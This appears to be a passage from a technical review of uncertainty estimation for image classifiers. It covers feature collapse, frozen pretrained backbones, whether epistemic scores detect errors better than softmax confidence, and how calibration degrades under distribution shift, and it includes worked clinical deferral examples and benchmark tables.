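DDU's density ranked first in the table of foreign images but ranks last in this one. In the driving simulation it was below chance, so a car that handed over control on low density alone would have done slightly worse than one that handed over at random. The test is a little unfair to Mukhoti and colleagues, who use density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and use the softmax output to detect ambiguous ones. But it shows that a system can go badly wrong if it relies on a good novelty detector to detect errors.

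SNGP did better, probably because its uncertainty comes from the prediction itself, while density estimates don't use the head's prediction. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only one of these methods that consistently beat softmax entropy. On the driving task, though, SNGP and softmax entropy performed about equally well.

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the distance-preservation constraint in networks that classified rotated digits. Strengthening it did not clearly improve the uncertainty estimates from DUQ, SNGP or DDU, as it should have if distance preservation were what makes these methods work. Only a method that also trains the network to reconstruct its input improved steadily as the constraint got stronger.

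In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) compared backbones with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with residual connections plus a limit on stretching. The full constraint reduced collapse, but they credit most of the reduction to the residual connections. That makes sense, because a block that adds its input to its output passes most of the input on even without a limit on g. It also suggests that the use of VGG-19, which has no residual connections, explains much of the chance-level result in the 2021 comparison.

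The full constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it did not help significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. It could also make the classifier less accurate on shifted data. For example, a classifier whose backbone must preserve colour can become worse at recognising digits when their colours change, because its head may learn to rely on colour.

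Reconstruction did no better in their tests. They added a loss term that trained the backbone to produce features from which a second network could rebuild the image. Some features that didn't help distinguish the classes still collapsed completely, and the small gains on digits disappeared on CIFAR-100. Postels and colleagues had found that reconstruction responded most to tuning, but they measured this on rotated digits, so the two results are compatible.

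### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Even a perfectly bi-Lipschitz backbone would preserve only the distance its designers chose, which in these methods is ordinary distance between pixel values. Shifting a retinal camera slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel near a blood vessel, while a tiny haemorrhage changes only a few dozen pixels. The shift therefore produces a larger distance than the haemorrhage, although a doctor would care only about the haemorrhage.

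Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why stronger constraints did not help. Franchi and colleagues add that in spaces with thousands of dimensions, most points are almost equally far from one another, so pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the upper limit makes a network insensitive to meaningless pixel changes and the lower limit makes it sensitive to meaningful ones, so that training produces a sensible measure of distance. But both limits apply to every change regardless of its meaning, including the shifted camera and the haemorrhage. The network can learn which of these matters more only from the labels, which caused the original problem.

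Some researchers have therefore dropped the constraint. Franchi and colleagues train a set of reference vectors in feature space, with extra loss terms that keep the vectors apart and tie them to the network's errors. Zhang, Das and Kumar (*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, 2024) use a similar design and argue that tight limits on stretching make collapse worse, because the outputs of such a function bunch around their average. Bunching alone does not show collapse, though. Dividing every feature by ten also bunches the outputs, yet it loses no information and would not change a Mahalanobis distance.

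### Frozen backbones

A team that downloads a backbone and trains only a head cannot add spectral normalisation, because the constraint applies while the backbone is being trained. The team may not need it, because general-purpose backbones are trained on very varied images, often without class labels, which rewards features that distinguish a retina from an orange.

Two studies detected unfamiliar inputs from frozen features, which would have been impossible if the features had collapsed. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) found that frozen features were enough for accurate detection without class labels, in both images and text. Detection improved with the quality of the backbone. As backbones grew, the choice of detector mattered less, and the gap between methods that examine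 an input's neighbourhood and methods that use the overall shape of the data disappeared. The head proposed in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* also improved detection on frozen features from a large DINOv3 model, with CIFAR images as the familiar data.

CIFAR photographs show animals and vehicles, which general-purpose backbones represent well. In narrower domains, how well the features separate unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of novelty. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its nearest neighbours in the features of a frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. For images from a different domain, the FPR@95 was 0.9 per cent, which is close to perfect. For images from the same domain whose class was missing from the training data, it was 79.7 per cent, which is close to useless. They also fine-tuned an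 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the narrow domain. It too detected foreign domains better than missing classes, but the gap was smaller. Its FPR@95 was much worse than DINOv2's on foreign domains, at 38.9 per cent, and somewhat better on missing classes, at 61.8 per cent. The two backbones differ in more than the fine-tuning, so the exact gaps can't be attributed to it alone, but it is plausible that fine-tuning sharpens distinctions within the domain at the expense of those outside it.

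In a retinal clinic, a frozen general-purpose backbone would therefore probably detect a photograph of the wrong body part but could easily miss a rare disease. A known disease photographed with a new camera falls between those cases, and neither figure covers it.

Starting from a good backbone also helps when engineers train the whole network. When Charpentier and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, DUE's average detection score for a CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 80 to 90 out of 100. That is a larger improvement than they saw from any constraint on CIFAR-100. However, training the backbone and the uncertainty head together gave better results on most measures than freezing the backbone and fitting only the head.

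### Reading an earlier layer

If the last layers have discarded something, an earlier layer may still have it. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to add uncertainty to a classifier without retraining its backbone. At every layer they compute

collapse ratio = variance within classes ÷ total variance

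adding up the variance over all features. A ratio near zero means that all images of a class have almost the same features. They treat anything below 0.2 as collapsed. They also record how accurately one could classify validation images by picking the nearest class average at that layer. Then they choose the most accurate layer whose ratio is still above 0.2, compress its output to a shorter vector, and fit a density and a Bayesian linear head there. In effect, they cut off the final layers and treat the rest as the backbone.

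In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer with spectral normalisation, but fell below 0.2 earlier without it. Even without spectral normalisation, several earlier layers had not collapsed and classified nearly as well as the final one. Using an earlier layer improved detection most clearly in a VGG-16 distinguishing digits from clothing, where AUROC rose from 0.93 at the usual layer to a value that rounded to 1.0. With a ResNet-18, AUROC was 0.99 at either layer. In a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the earlier layer reduced calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, but also lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 95.8 per cent.

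These are small networks and easy detection tasks. The collapse ratio is also just a proxy, because it measures variety only among familiar images. A backbone could keep plenty of variety within each class and still map images of a new disease into the middle of a known class.

Some evidence suggests that depth matters in large pretrained backbones too. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that combining selected intermediate layers of pretrained models improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and that the final layer was not always the best one. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained probes at many points inside pretrained vision transformers. When the new task's images differed from the pretraining data, probes on deeper layers performed worse, and the best probes were attached inside a block rather than at its output. The study measured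 the probes' accuracy, not their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a final layer that has lost information a classifier needs may well have lost signs of unfamiliarity too.

### Checks for collapse

All the useful checks need a sample of unfamiliar inputs, which should resemble those the system might encounter in use. For a retinal classifier, the sample could include photographs from another manufacturer's camera, images of diseases deliberately left out of training, and badly focused images. Handwritten digits are so easy to distinguish from retinal photographs that testing on them shows little unless the features fail to separate them.

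Fitting the same simple detector, such as a Mahalanobis distance, to the features at several depths can show where the network stops separating unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. If an earlier layer separates them and the last one does not, the layers in between have lost the difference. If no layer separates them, reading earlier layers will not help, and the system needs another backbone or a separate detector. The collapse ratio is a quicker first check because it needs only labelled familiar images.

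**Measure the effective rank.** This is roughly the number of directions that the features really use. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th main axis of the data,

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Variance spread evenly over four axes gives an effective rank of 4, while a split of 99 per cent and 1 per cent over two axes gives 1.06. A vector of 1,024 features with an effective rank of 3 has little room for differences that the labels do not require. Such a low rank is a warning that the features may not separate unfamiliar inputs, but it does not prove this, because the rank is measured on familiar images. An unfamiliar image may still stand out along an axis on which familiar ones barely vary.

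One test is to pool 500 familiar photographs that the network has not trained on with 500 unfamiliar ones, then count how many of each unfamiliar photograph's ten nearest neighbours in feature space are familiar. The count will average about five if the features do not separate the groups, and close to zero if they do. This test can make the features look more useful than they are. Photographs from one new camera might form a tight cluster in the middle of the familiar ones, so that their neighbours are all unfamiliar but any distance-based score for them is still in the normal range.

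Yang and colleagues' filter avoids that problem. It uses the frozen DINOv2 features to measure an image's distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the training set, with the threshold set so that 99 per cent of training images pass. Setting the threshold on separate familiar images is safer, because a training image would otherwise count itself as its nearest neighbour. If the filter flags only about 1 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs, the features do not distinguish them by distance. Running the filter on both the original and the fine-tuned backbone shows whether fine-tuning caused this. Yang and colleagues also use the filter in operation, with a second detector that checks the fine-tuned features of images that pass.

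Smith and colleagues describe a way to search for pairs of very different images with nearly the same features. Every network with fewer features than pixels has such pairs, so finding one is informative only if both images could plausibly come from a camera.

The score that triggers deferral needs the same test as the features, because a difference in the features may not affect the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. A clinic that retrains a linear head on ten times as many photographs could therefore find that the head's variance no longer flags the images it used to flag, even though their features have not changed.

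## Does epistemic uncertainty find errors better than plain confidence?

When inputs resemble the training data, epistemic uncertainty usually doesn't find errors better than plain confidence. In the large comparisons, epistemic and novelty scores find about as many errors as confidence or fewer, because many errors occur on familiar but ambiguous inputs. Mutual information clearly beat confidence in one study of retinopathy grading, but that study counted only missed severe disease as an error and used a fully Bayesian network.

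### How a perfect novelty detector can miss most errors

Ambiguity is common even in clean photographs. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) cites a finding that people disagree about the right class for 29.9 per cent of the images in ImageNet. A purely epistemic score should not flag such images, even though a classifier will get many of them wrong.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 retinal photographs and gets 100 wrong, and the doctors have time to review 150. The numbers are invented.

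| Kind of photograph | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 760 | 0 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 140 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 30 |

A perfect novelty detector sends the doctors all 100 unfamiliar photographs, which include 30 errors. It cannot rank the other 900, so the remaining 50 reviews go to random photographs and catch about four more errors, for a total of about 34.

Suppose that the 150 least confident predictions are on 110 ambiguous photographs, 20 unfamiliar ones and 20 clear ones. If errors are spread evenly within each kind, reviewing these predictions catches 55 + 6 = 61 errors. Confidence finds only a fifth of the unfamiliar photographs, but it catches nearly twice as many errors as the novelty detector. The novelty detector's AUROC is 1.00 for unfamiliar photographs but only 0.61 for errors.

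A different mix of errors would reverse the result. With 70 errors on unfamiliar photographs and 30 on ambiguous ones, the novelty detector would catch about 72. Confidence would catch about 38 if it found the same share of each kind as before. A clinic can learn its mix only by checking a sample of its classifier's errors.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on six image collections, including wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam) and tissue slides (Camelyon). They used convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For an epistemic score, they left dropout on at prediction time, ran each image through the network 50 times and computed the mutual information. They also measured the Mahalanobis distance of the transformer's features.

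The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on ordinary test images. Lower is better.

| Images | Convolutional: confidence | Convolutional: confidence averaged over dropout | Convolutional: dropout mutual information | Transformer: confidence | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 86.1 | 188 |
| BREEDS (from ImageNet) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 1.89 | 4.71 |
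| Camelyon | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 5.21 |

The two dropout columns are the fairest comparison, because both scores come from the same 50 passes. Mutual information did worse than averaged confidence on all six collections, usually by a small margin. Averaging over dropout helped, but scoring by the disagreement between passes did not help further. The Mahalanobis distance also did worse than confidence on every collection, and its advantages appeared mainly on test images from classes absent from training.

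Jaeger and colleagues also tested the theoretical prediction that expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual passes, works best on familiar images, where ambiguity causes most errors, while mutual information works best on new classes. Expected entropy generally did better on familiar images, but mutual information did not perform best on shifted ones.

They also found that rounding can make confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, any probability above about 0.99999997 becomes exactly 1, so a very confident classifier gives many images the same score. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered confidence's AUROC for errors from 0.949 to 0.859. A team that compares an epistemic score with confidence computed this way could therefore mistake the effect of rounding for a large improvement. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits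 by a constant before the softmax, largely avoids the problem.

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six medical datasets, including 780 breast ultrasound scans and 88,702 retinal photographs. They tested nine scores, including a Kronecker-factored last-layer Laplace approximation, dropout, DUQ and ensembles of three networks. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tried two more network designs for the scores that needed no special training. No score consistently beat confidence across these experiments.

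TrustScore, a distance-based score, compares the distance from an input's features to the nearest training example of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Its weakest results were on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space and it did much worse than confidence. Such a score depends on well-separated features, but a classifier tends to make more errors where the features overlap.

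Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because it rewards a method for preventing errors as well as finding them. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer the AUROC for errors, because a more accurate classifier gets a better risk-coverage curve even if its score ranks errors no better. The choice of metric can change which method ranks first. ConfidNet, a small network trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives the true class, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than dropout-averaged confidence. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout-averaged confidence had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets.

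AURC has also drawn criticism for giving great weight to the most confident cases. In a list of ten cases ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds about 29 times as much to the area as an error in last place, because it counts at every coverage and makes up a larger share of the accepted cases when few are accepted. Rabanser and Papernot describe a 2024 replacement that multiplies by coverage, which would lower the ratio to ten. The small differences between the dropout scores in the table therefore deserve little weight. But confidence held up under both AURC and AUROC, so the main finding does not depend on the metric.

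### Why so many scores rank cases alike

The formula for a last-layer Laplace approximation may explain why the method made so little difference on familiar images. For two classes, the formula divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. If v is 0.05, the divisor is 1.01, so a logit of 2 becomes 1.98. With variances this small, two cases can swap places in the confidence ranking only if their logits were already within about 1 per cent of each other. The ranking can change much only if the variance is large and differs between cases.

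Rabanser and Papernot offer a more general way to see what a better score could achieve. They compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy a on all cases, the perfect ordering's accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c otherwise

The selective-classification gap is this value minus the accuracy that the real score achieves. They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of several terms:

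gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + other slack

- Bayes noise is the ambiguity that would remain for the best possible classifier.
- Approximation error measures how far the trained classifier falls short of that best one on the accepted cases.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases.
- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite sample and shrinks as one over the square root of its size.
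- The remaining slack covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Only the ranking error measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the average chance of a correct answer among the cases the best ranking would accept, minus the same average among the cases actually accepted using the score.

In the clinic with 1,000 photographs, the classifier gets 100 wrong and the system accepts 850, leaving 150 for doctors to review. A perfect ordering would therefore put every error among the reviewed photographs. When photographs are ordered by confidence, 39 errors are accepted, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. But no score based on the images can close that gap completely, because they don't show which of the ambiguous photographs the classifier got wrong. Under the best achievable score, doctors would review all 140 ambiguous photographs and ten unfamiliar ones, catching 73 errors and missing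 27. Ranking error therefore accounts for only 1.4 points of confidence's gap, compared with 4.6 of the novelty detector's 7.8 points. To remove the remaining 3.2 points, the clinic would need a better classifier, clearer photographs or more reviews.

Rescaling confidence rarely reduces the ranking error, because a rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order, as in the ten-case example, defers the same ones. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, because confidence depends on all the logits. A case with logits 2.2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.82, and one with logits 1.4, 0 and −10 has 0.80. Dividing every logit by 2 changes these to 0.60 and 0.67, which reverses their order. The first case loses more confidence because both of its other classes gain substantial probability when the differences between logits shrink. Such swaps mattered little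 in Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three network designs on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Some other calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a bin the same score, so the choice of which to defer among them becomes random.

Information that could reorder cases did reduce the gap. Ensembles of five full networks gave the largest improvement, and a training method that relabels doubtful examples gave a smaller one. Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembles did not consistently improve error ranking, but they used three-member ensembles and medical images, so the results don't directly conflict. Neither result shows that five heads on one frozen backbone would help, because such heads share all their features.

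Rabanser and Papernot also suggest testing directly for unused information by training a second model to predict the first one's errors from its features and outputs. If the second model ranks errors better than confidence does on new labelled cases, the features contain information that confidence doesn't capture. If no such model does better, little ranking error is left to remove. The test can give a disappointing result, as it did in the river-temperature study by Yu and colleagues, where a richer score brought no reliable saving.

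### Newer tests with frozen foundation models

In *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), confidence worked very well on one task and failed on another. The paper compared 17 existing scores with a new one that measures how much a classifier's prediction changes when the classifier is given only parts of the image. A prediction counted as a failure if its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels, was among the worst quarter.

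On three ImageNet classifiers, confidence detected failures with an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.923, while the new score reached only 0.641 to 0.717. On chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, confidence had an AUROC of 0.401, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance and DDU's feature density reached 0.754, and the new score reached 0.784. Confidence did even worse for heads trained on frozen foundation models, with an AUROC of 0.095 for CLIP and 0.206 for its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP.

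Confidence still contained information despite its AUROC of 0.095, since reversing the score would have given 0.905, better than the new score's 0.825 on the same model. Confidence probably ranked cases backwards because an X-ray can show several findings or none, so the highest probability doesn't measure the chance of being right. A healthy chest should have a low probability for every finding, which this definition treats as low confidence even if the model is sure. The training also gave extra weight to rare findings, which tends to inflate their probabilities.

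Combining the scores supports this explanation. Mahbub and colleagues combined them using a logistic regression fitted to labelled cases, and such a regression can reverse a score that ranks cases in the wrong order. Entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.177 on the X-rays, yet removing it hurt the combined score more than removing any other score. Entropy's failure there is a good reason to check what "confidence" means for a task with several labels, but it is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is better. Among scores from an ensemble of five networks, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.813 and the variance between members only 0.658.

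Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlowVLM*, tested an epistemic score on features from two frozen models, CLIP and SigLIP, which place images and text in the same feature space. To classify an image, the system picks the class name whose features lie closest. The score is

u = −log p(image) − log p(predicted class | image)

The first term is high when an image is unusual, and the second is high when images like it rarely go with the predicted class. Nautiyal and colleagues estimated both densities from a million captioned images, without changing the backbones.

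The new score was compared with an older one that adds the rarity of the image to the rarity of the class name, as if the two were independent. After rejecting the 90 per cent of images with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was higher with the new score in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The new score also measures how well the prediction fits the image, which is close to what confidence measures. The main comparison has no plain-confidence baseline, so it shows how to improve a density score but not whether density is better than confidence. Nine in ten is also far more images than most clinics could defer.

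### Retinopathy grading with a fully Bayesian network

The best result for epistemic uncertainty comes from Toure and Stephens, in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They asked whether a score could find cases of severe disease that the classifier had labeled safe. Mutual information suits this goal poorly because it gives one number for all classes. Uncertainty between two harmless grades can produce the same value as uncertainty between a harmless grade and a severe one.

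They therefore divide mutual information into a contribution from each class. A Bayesian network makes several predictions for one image, and μₖ and Var(pₖ) are the mean and variance of the probability of class k across them. Entropy is a sum of terms −p ln p, each with second derivative −1/p. Approximating it by a quadratic around the mean prediction gives

mutual information ≈ Σ Cₖ, where Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

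Dividing the variance by the average probability gives more weight to classes with low averages. A variance of 0.0009 contributes 0.0075 for a grade with an average probability of 0.06, but only 0.0009 for a grade with an average of 0.5. The undivided variance has to be small for any class with a low average probability, including a severe grade whose average is close to zero.

Toure and Stephens trained a network with a distribution over all its weights. The training photographs came from a pool of 39,970 and had four grades, two safe and two severe. Each prediction used 30 samples of the weights. They define risk as the share of accepted severe cases classified as safe. The table gives the average risk over all coverages and the risk after deferring a fifth of the cases.

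| Score | Average risk | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Summed variance of severe grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Larger Cₖ of the two severe grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

The class-specific score reduced the average risk by 34.7 per cent compared with mutual information, which did much better than confidence. The improvements were smaller at 80 per cent coverage, where the classifier still labelled 30 per cent of the accepted severe cases as safe.

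The average risk exaggerates the problem with confidence. For confidence, the average is so far above the risk at 80 per cent coverage that the risk must rise as the system defers more cases. This can happen without any more missed disease if deferring low-confidence cases mostly removes severe cases that the classifier had graded correctly, because the missed cases then make up a larger share of the severe cases left. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, since none of the ten scores simply ranks cases by the predicted probability of a severe grade, which would be a natural form of confidence for this goal.

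The result also depends on how the network estimates its uncertainty. When Toure and Stephens used dropout instead, the class-specific score and mutual information had nearly the same average risk, at 0.419 and 0.425. The lowest average risk, 0.197, came from a different score, based on whether probability moves between safe and severe grades from one pass to the next. Neither experiment used a Bayesian head on a frozen backbone, so the 34.7 per cent reduction is not evidence for last-layer estimates.

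### Telling the two uncertainties apart

Separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could be useful even if neither finds more errors than confidence, because the two kinds of uncertainty require different responses. A clear but unfamiliar photograph is worth sending to an expert, while a badly blurred one may need retaking. This works only if the two estimates do not simply rise and fall together.

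Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were strongly correlated, at 0.88 or more on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 or more on ImageNet. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a high correlation does not prove that the estimates fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If blurred images also tend to be unusual, accurate estimates of both kinds will be correlated.

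The correlation still matters for deferral, whatever its cause. If both estimates rank the images in nearly the same order, a system will send mostly the same patients to the doctor whichever estimate it uses.

de Jong and colleagues instead change one source of uncertainty at a time. Training on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, uₑ. Shuffling the labels of more and more training examples should change only the aleatoric estimate, uₐ. They use the fall in accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true uncertainties, Uₑ and Uₐ, and combine four correlations, ρ, into one error:

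error = ¼ ( |ρ(uₐ, Uₐ) − 1| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₑ) − 1| + |ρ(uₐ, Uₑ)| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₐ)| )

The first two terms check that each estimate tracks its own source of uncertainty, and the last two check that it is unaffected by the other source. The usual method, which uses mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty and expected entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, generally passed the first check but not the second. This is partly because, with two classes, the two estimates add up to at most one bit, so if the expected entropy is 0.9 bits, the mutual information cannot exceed 0.1 bits. A photograph that is both blurred and unfamiliar therefore cannot score high on both.

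Pretraining made it harder to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights. Their epistemic estimates were tiny compared with those from training from scratch, presumably because networks that start from the same weights end up much alike. The epistemic estimate also followed label noise and the aleatoric estimate followed data size, each with a correlation above 0.9. The combined error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for training from scratch. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better. Its epistemic estimate followed data size closely and barely correlated with label noise (0.015), although its aleatoric estimate still followed data size.

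These correlations are limited evidence about deferral. They don't measure the size of a change, so an epistemic estimate that rises only from 0.001 to 0.002 as noise increases can still have a correlation near 1. They also describe averages over a test set, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation on average does not guarantee good separation for individual images. Finally, the pretrained networks were fully fine-tuned, so the experiment does not test frozen backbones.

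In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Toure and Stephens tested a frozen backbone. They replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty. The ideal ratio is zero, meaning that epistemic uncertainty stays unchanged. For mutual information, the ratio was at most 0.04 in a small Bayesian network trained end to end, but between 0.74 and 1.83 with a Bayesian head on a frozen, pretrained ResNet. The class-specific scores did not help with the frozen ResNet, since their sum had slightly higher ratios than mutual information.

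They blame the frozen features, which nobody had trained to give sensible variances. That may be right, but the two networks also had different architectures, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. The last-layer formula doesn't make such a high ratio inevitable either. For two classes, mutual information is roughly p(1 − p)v/2. In the earlier example with 99 training inputs at (1, 0), it rises only from about 0.004 when the labels are unanimous to 0.005 when they are evenly split. Aleatoric entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.69 over the same range, so the ratio is only about 0.07. But this calculation covers only the direction in which the data lie. A real head also has directions with little data, where the prior determines the variance.

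Another kind of head uses an image's features to predict the classifier's loss instead of estimating epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof added a small network of this kind to pretrained vision transformers. Storing the frozen backbone's features cut the training time for a large model from 18 days to under two and a half hours on one graphics card.

Kirchhof concludes that these heads capture only aleatoric uncertainty, based on three findings. Images that people find ambiguous get higher scores. Cropping, blurring or covering an image raises its score. Scores on unseen datasets have the same distribution as scores on the pretraining data, whereas an epistemic score should be higher on new data. The third finding is the weakest evidence because the unseen datasets also contained ordinary photographs, which may not differ much from the 14 million images the backbone was trained on.

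Kirchhof sees it as an advantage that the head's score leaves out epistemic uncertainty, since a score that was high for every image in a new dataset would hide the differences between those images. In a clinic, such a head could help find the 70 errors on ambiguous photographs, but a separate novelty check would be needed for the 30 errors on unfamiliar ones.

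## Do the estimates hold up when the data change?

The estimates mostly do not hold up. When cloud obscures the images or they come from another laboratory, heads on frozen backbones make many more errors and still assign high confidence to a large share of them. Confidence can still separate errors from correct predictions better than chance, but less well than on familiar data. Bayesian heads are often less overconfident, but few studies have checked whether their scores identify errors better after a shift, which deferral requires.

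### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared 16 frozen backbones on satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on such images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They trained a linear head on each backbone for each of four classification datasets. Then, without retraining, they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

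On clean images, average accuracy was 84 per cent and the calibration error was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent under cloud of severity 3 and to 15 per cent at severity 5. Confidence fell much less. At severity 3, calibration error averaged 0.40 for the backbones trained on satellite images and 0.24 for those trained on ordinary photographs, and almost every model was overconfident. At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole scene, so some images may no longer contain enough information to classify them, and a classifier should have low confidence on those images.

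Results on clean images were also a poor guide to choosing a backbone. The backbones' rankings by calibration error on clean images and under severity-3 cloud were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The rank correlation for accuracy was 0.39.

To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues ranked the images by softmax confidence and computed the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the area beyond what a perfect ranking of the same predictions would give. The excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. They conclude that a system cannot avoid confident errors by deferring.

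That conclusion is a little too strong, because the excess area depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. If accuracy is a, a random ranking has an area of 1 − a and a perfect ranking has an area of (1 − a) + a ln a. A useless score therefore has an excess of −a ln a, which is a baseline for the measured values.

| Test images | Accuracy | Excess area, confidence | Excess area, random order | Share of the excess that confidence removes |
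|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 74% |
| Heaviest motion blur | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 58% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 49% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 29% |

The shares in the last two columns are rough and somewhat too high, because they assume every model had the average accuracy. Even so, confidence seems to have kept some of its value under severity-3 cloud and lost most of it at severity 5.

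Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a system defers the least confident tenth of the images. The improvement shrank to about zero under the heaviest corruption, and for a few backbones it turned negative. Much of that decline was unavoidable, because deferring a tenth of the images can raise accuracy by at most a ninth of its starting value. At cloud severity 3, even a confidence score that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would have raised accuracy only from 34 to 38 per cent. With that same score, the system would have to defer 62 per cent of the images to bring its error rate down to 10 per cent. An operator who had chosen a confidence threshold on clean images would probably defer far fewer, because so many of the wrong answers are confident.

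### What other heads could repair

Temperature scaling did not help with this problem. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as an operator with no labelled cloudy images would have to. At cloud severity 3, scaling changed the average calibration error of the satellite-trained backbones from 0.400 to 0.403.

At cloud severity 5, averaging five linear heads reduced calibration error by 0.182 on one backbone and increased it by 0.027 on another. The five heads were trained with a different algorithm than the single head, so the gains may come partly from the algorithm and not only from disagreement between the heads.

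The Gaussian-process head is the part of the study closest to a last-layer epistemic estimate. Under heavy cloud, it was about half as overconfident as the linear head and about as accurate. On clean images, though, its calibration error was 0.108, three times the linear head's 0.036. A head that was less confident about everything could produce the same pattern without being any better at ranking images by their risk of error.

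The choice of kernel also limits what the result shows. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a Matérn kernel, which decays with distance as the RBF kernel does, but the fit was unstable on several backbones. This shows that a distance-based head can be hard to fit on frozen features. They then switched to a linear kernel, which makes the head a version of the Bayesian linear model, so their result does not show what a distance-based head would do under cloud.

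### Features that barely move

To find out why the backbones trained on satellite images became more overconfident than the others, Lehmann and colleagues measured how far corrupting an image moved its features. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of a set of images in feature space before and after corruption. A value of 1 means the images have kept their positions relative to one another. The satellite-trained backbones averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61.

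The satellite-trained backbones also concentrated their variance in fewer directions, about 13, compared with 31 for the other backbones. Their confidence was barely related to how far an image's features moved (correlation −0.07, against −0.17 for the others). For 14 per cent of test images, they gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9 even though the features had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6 per cent for the other backbones.

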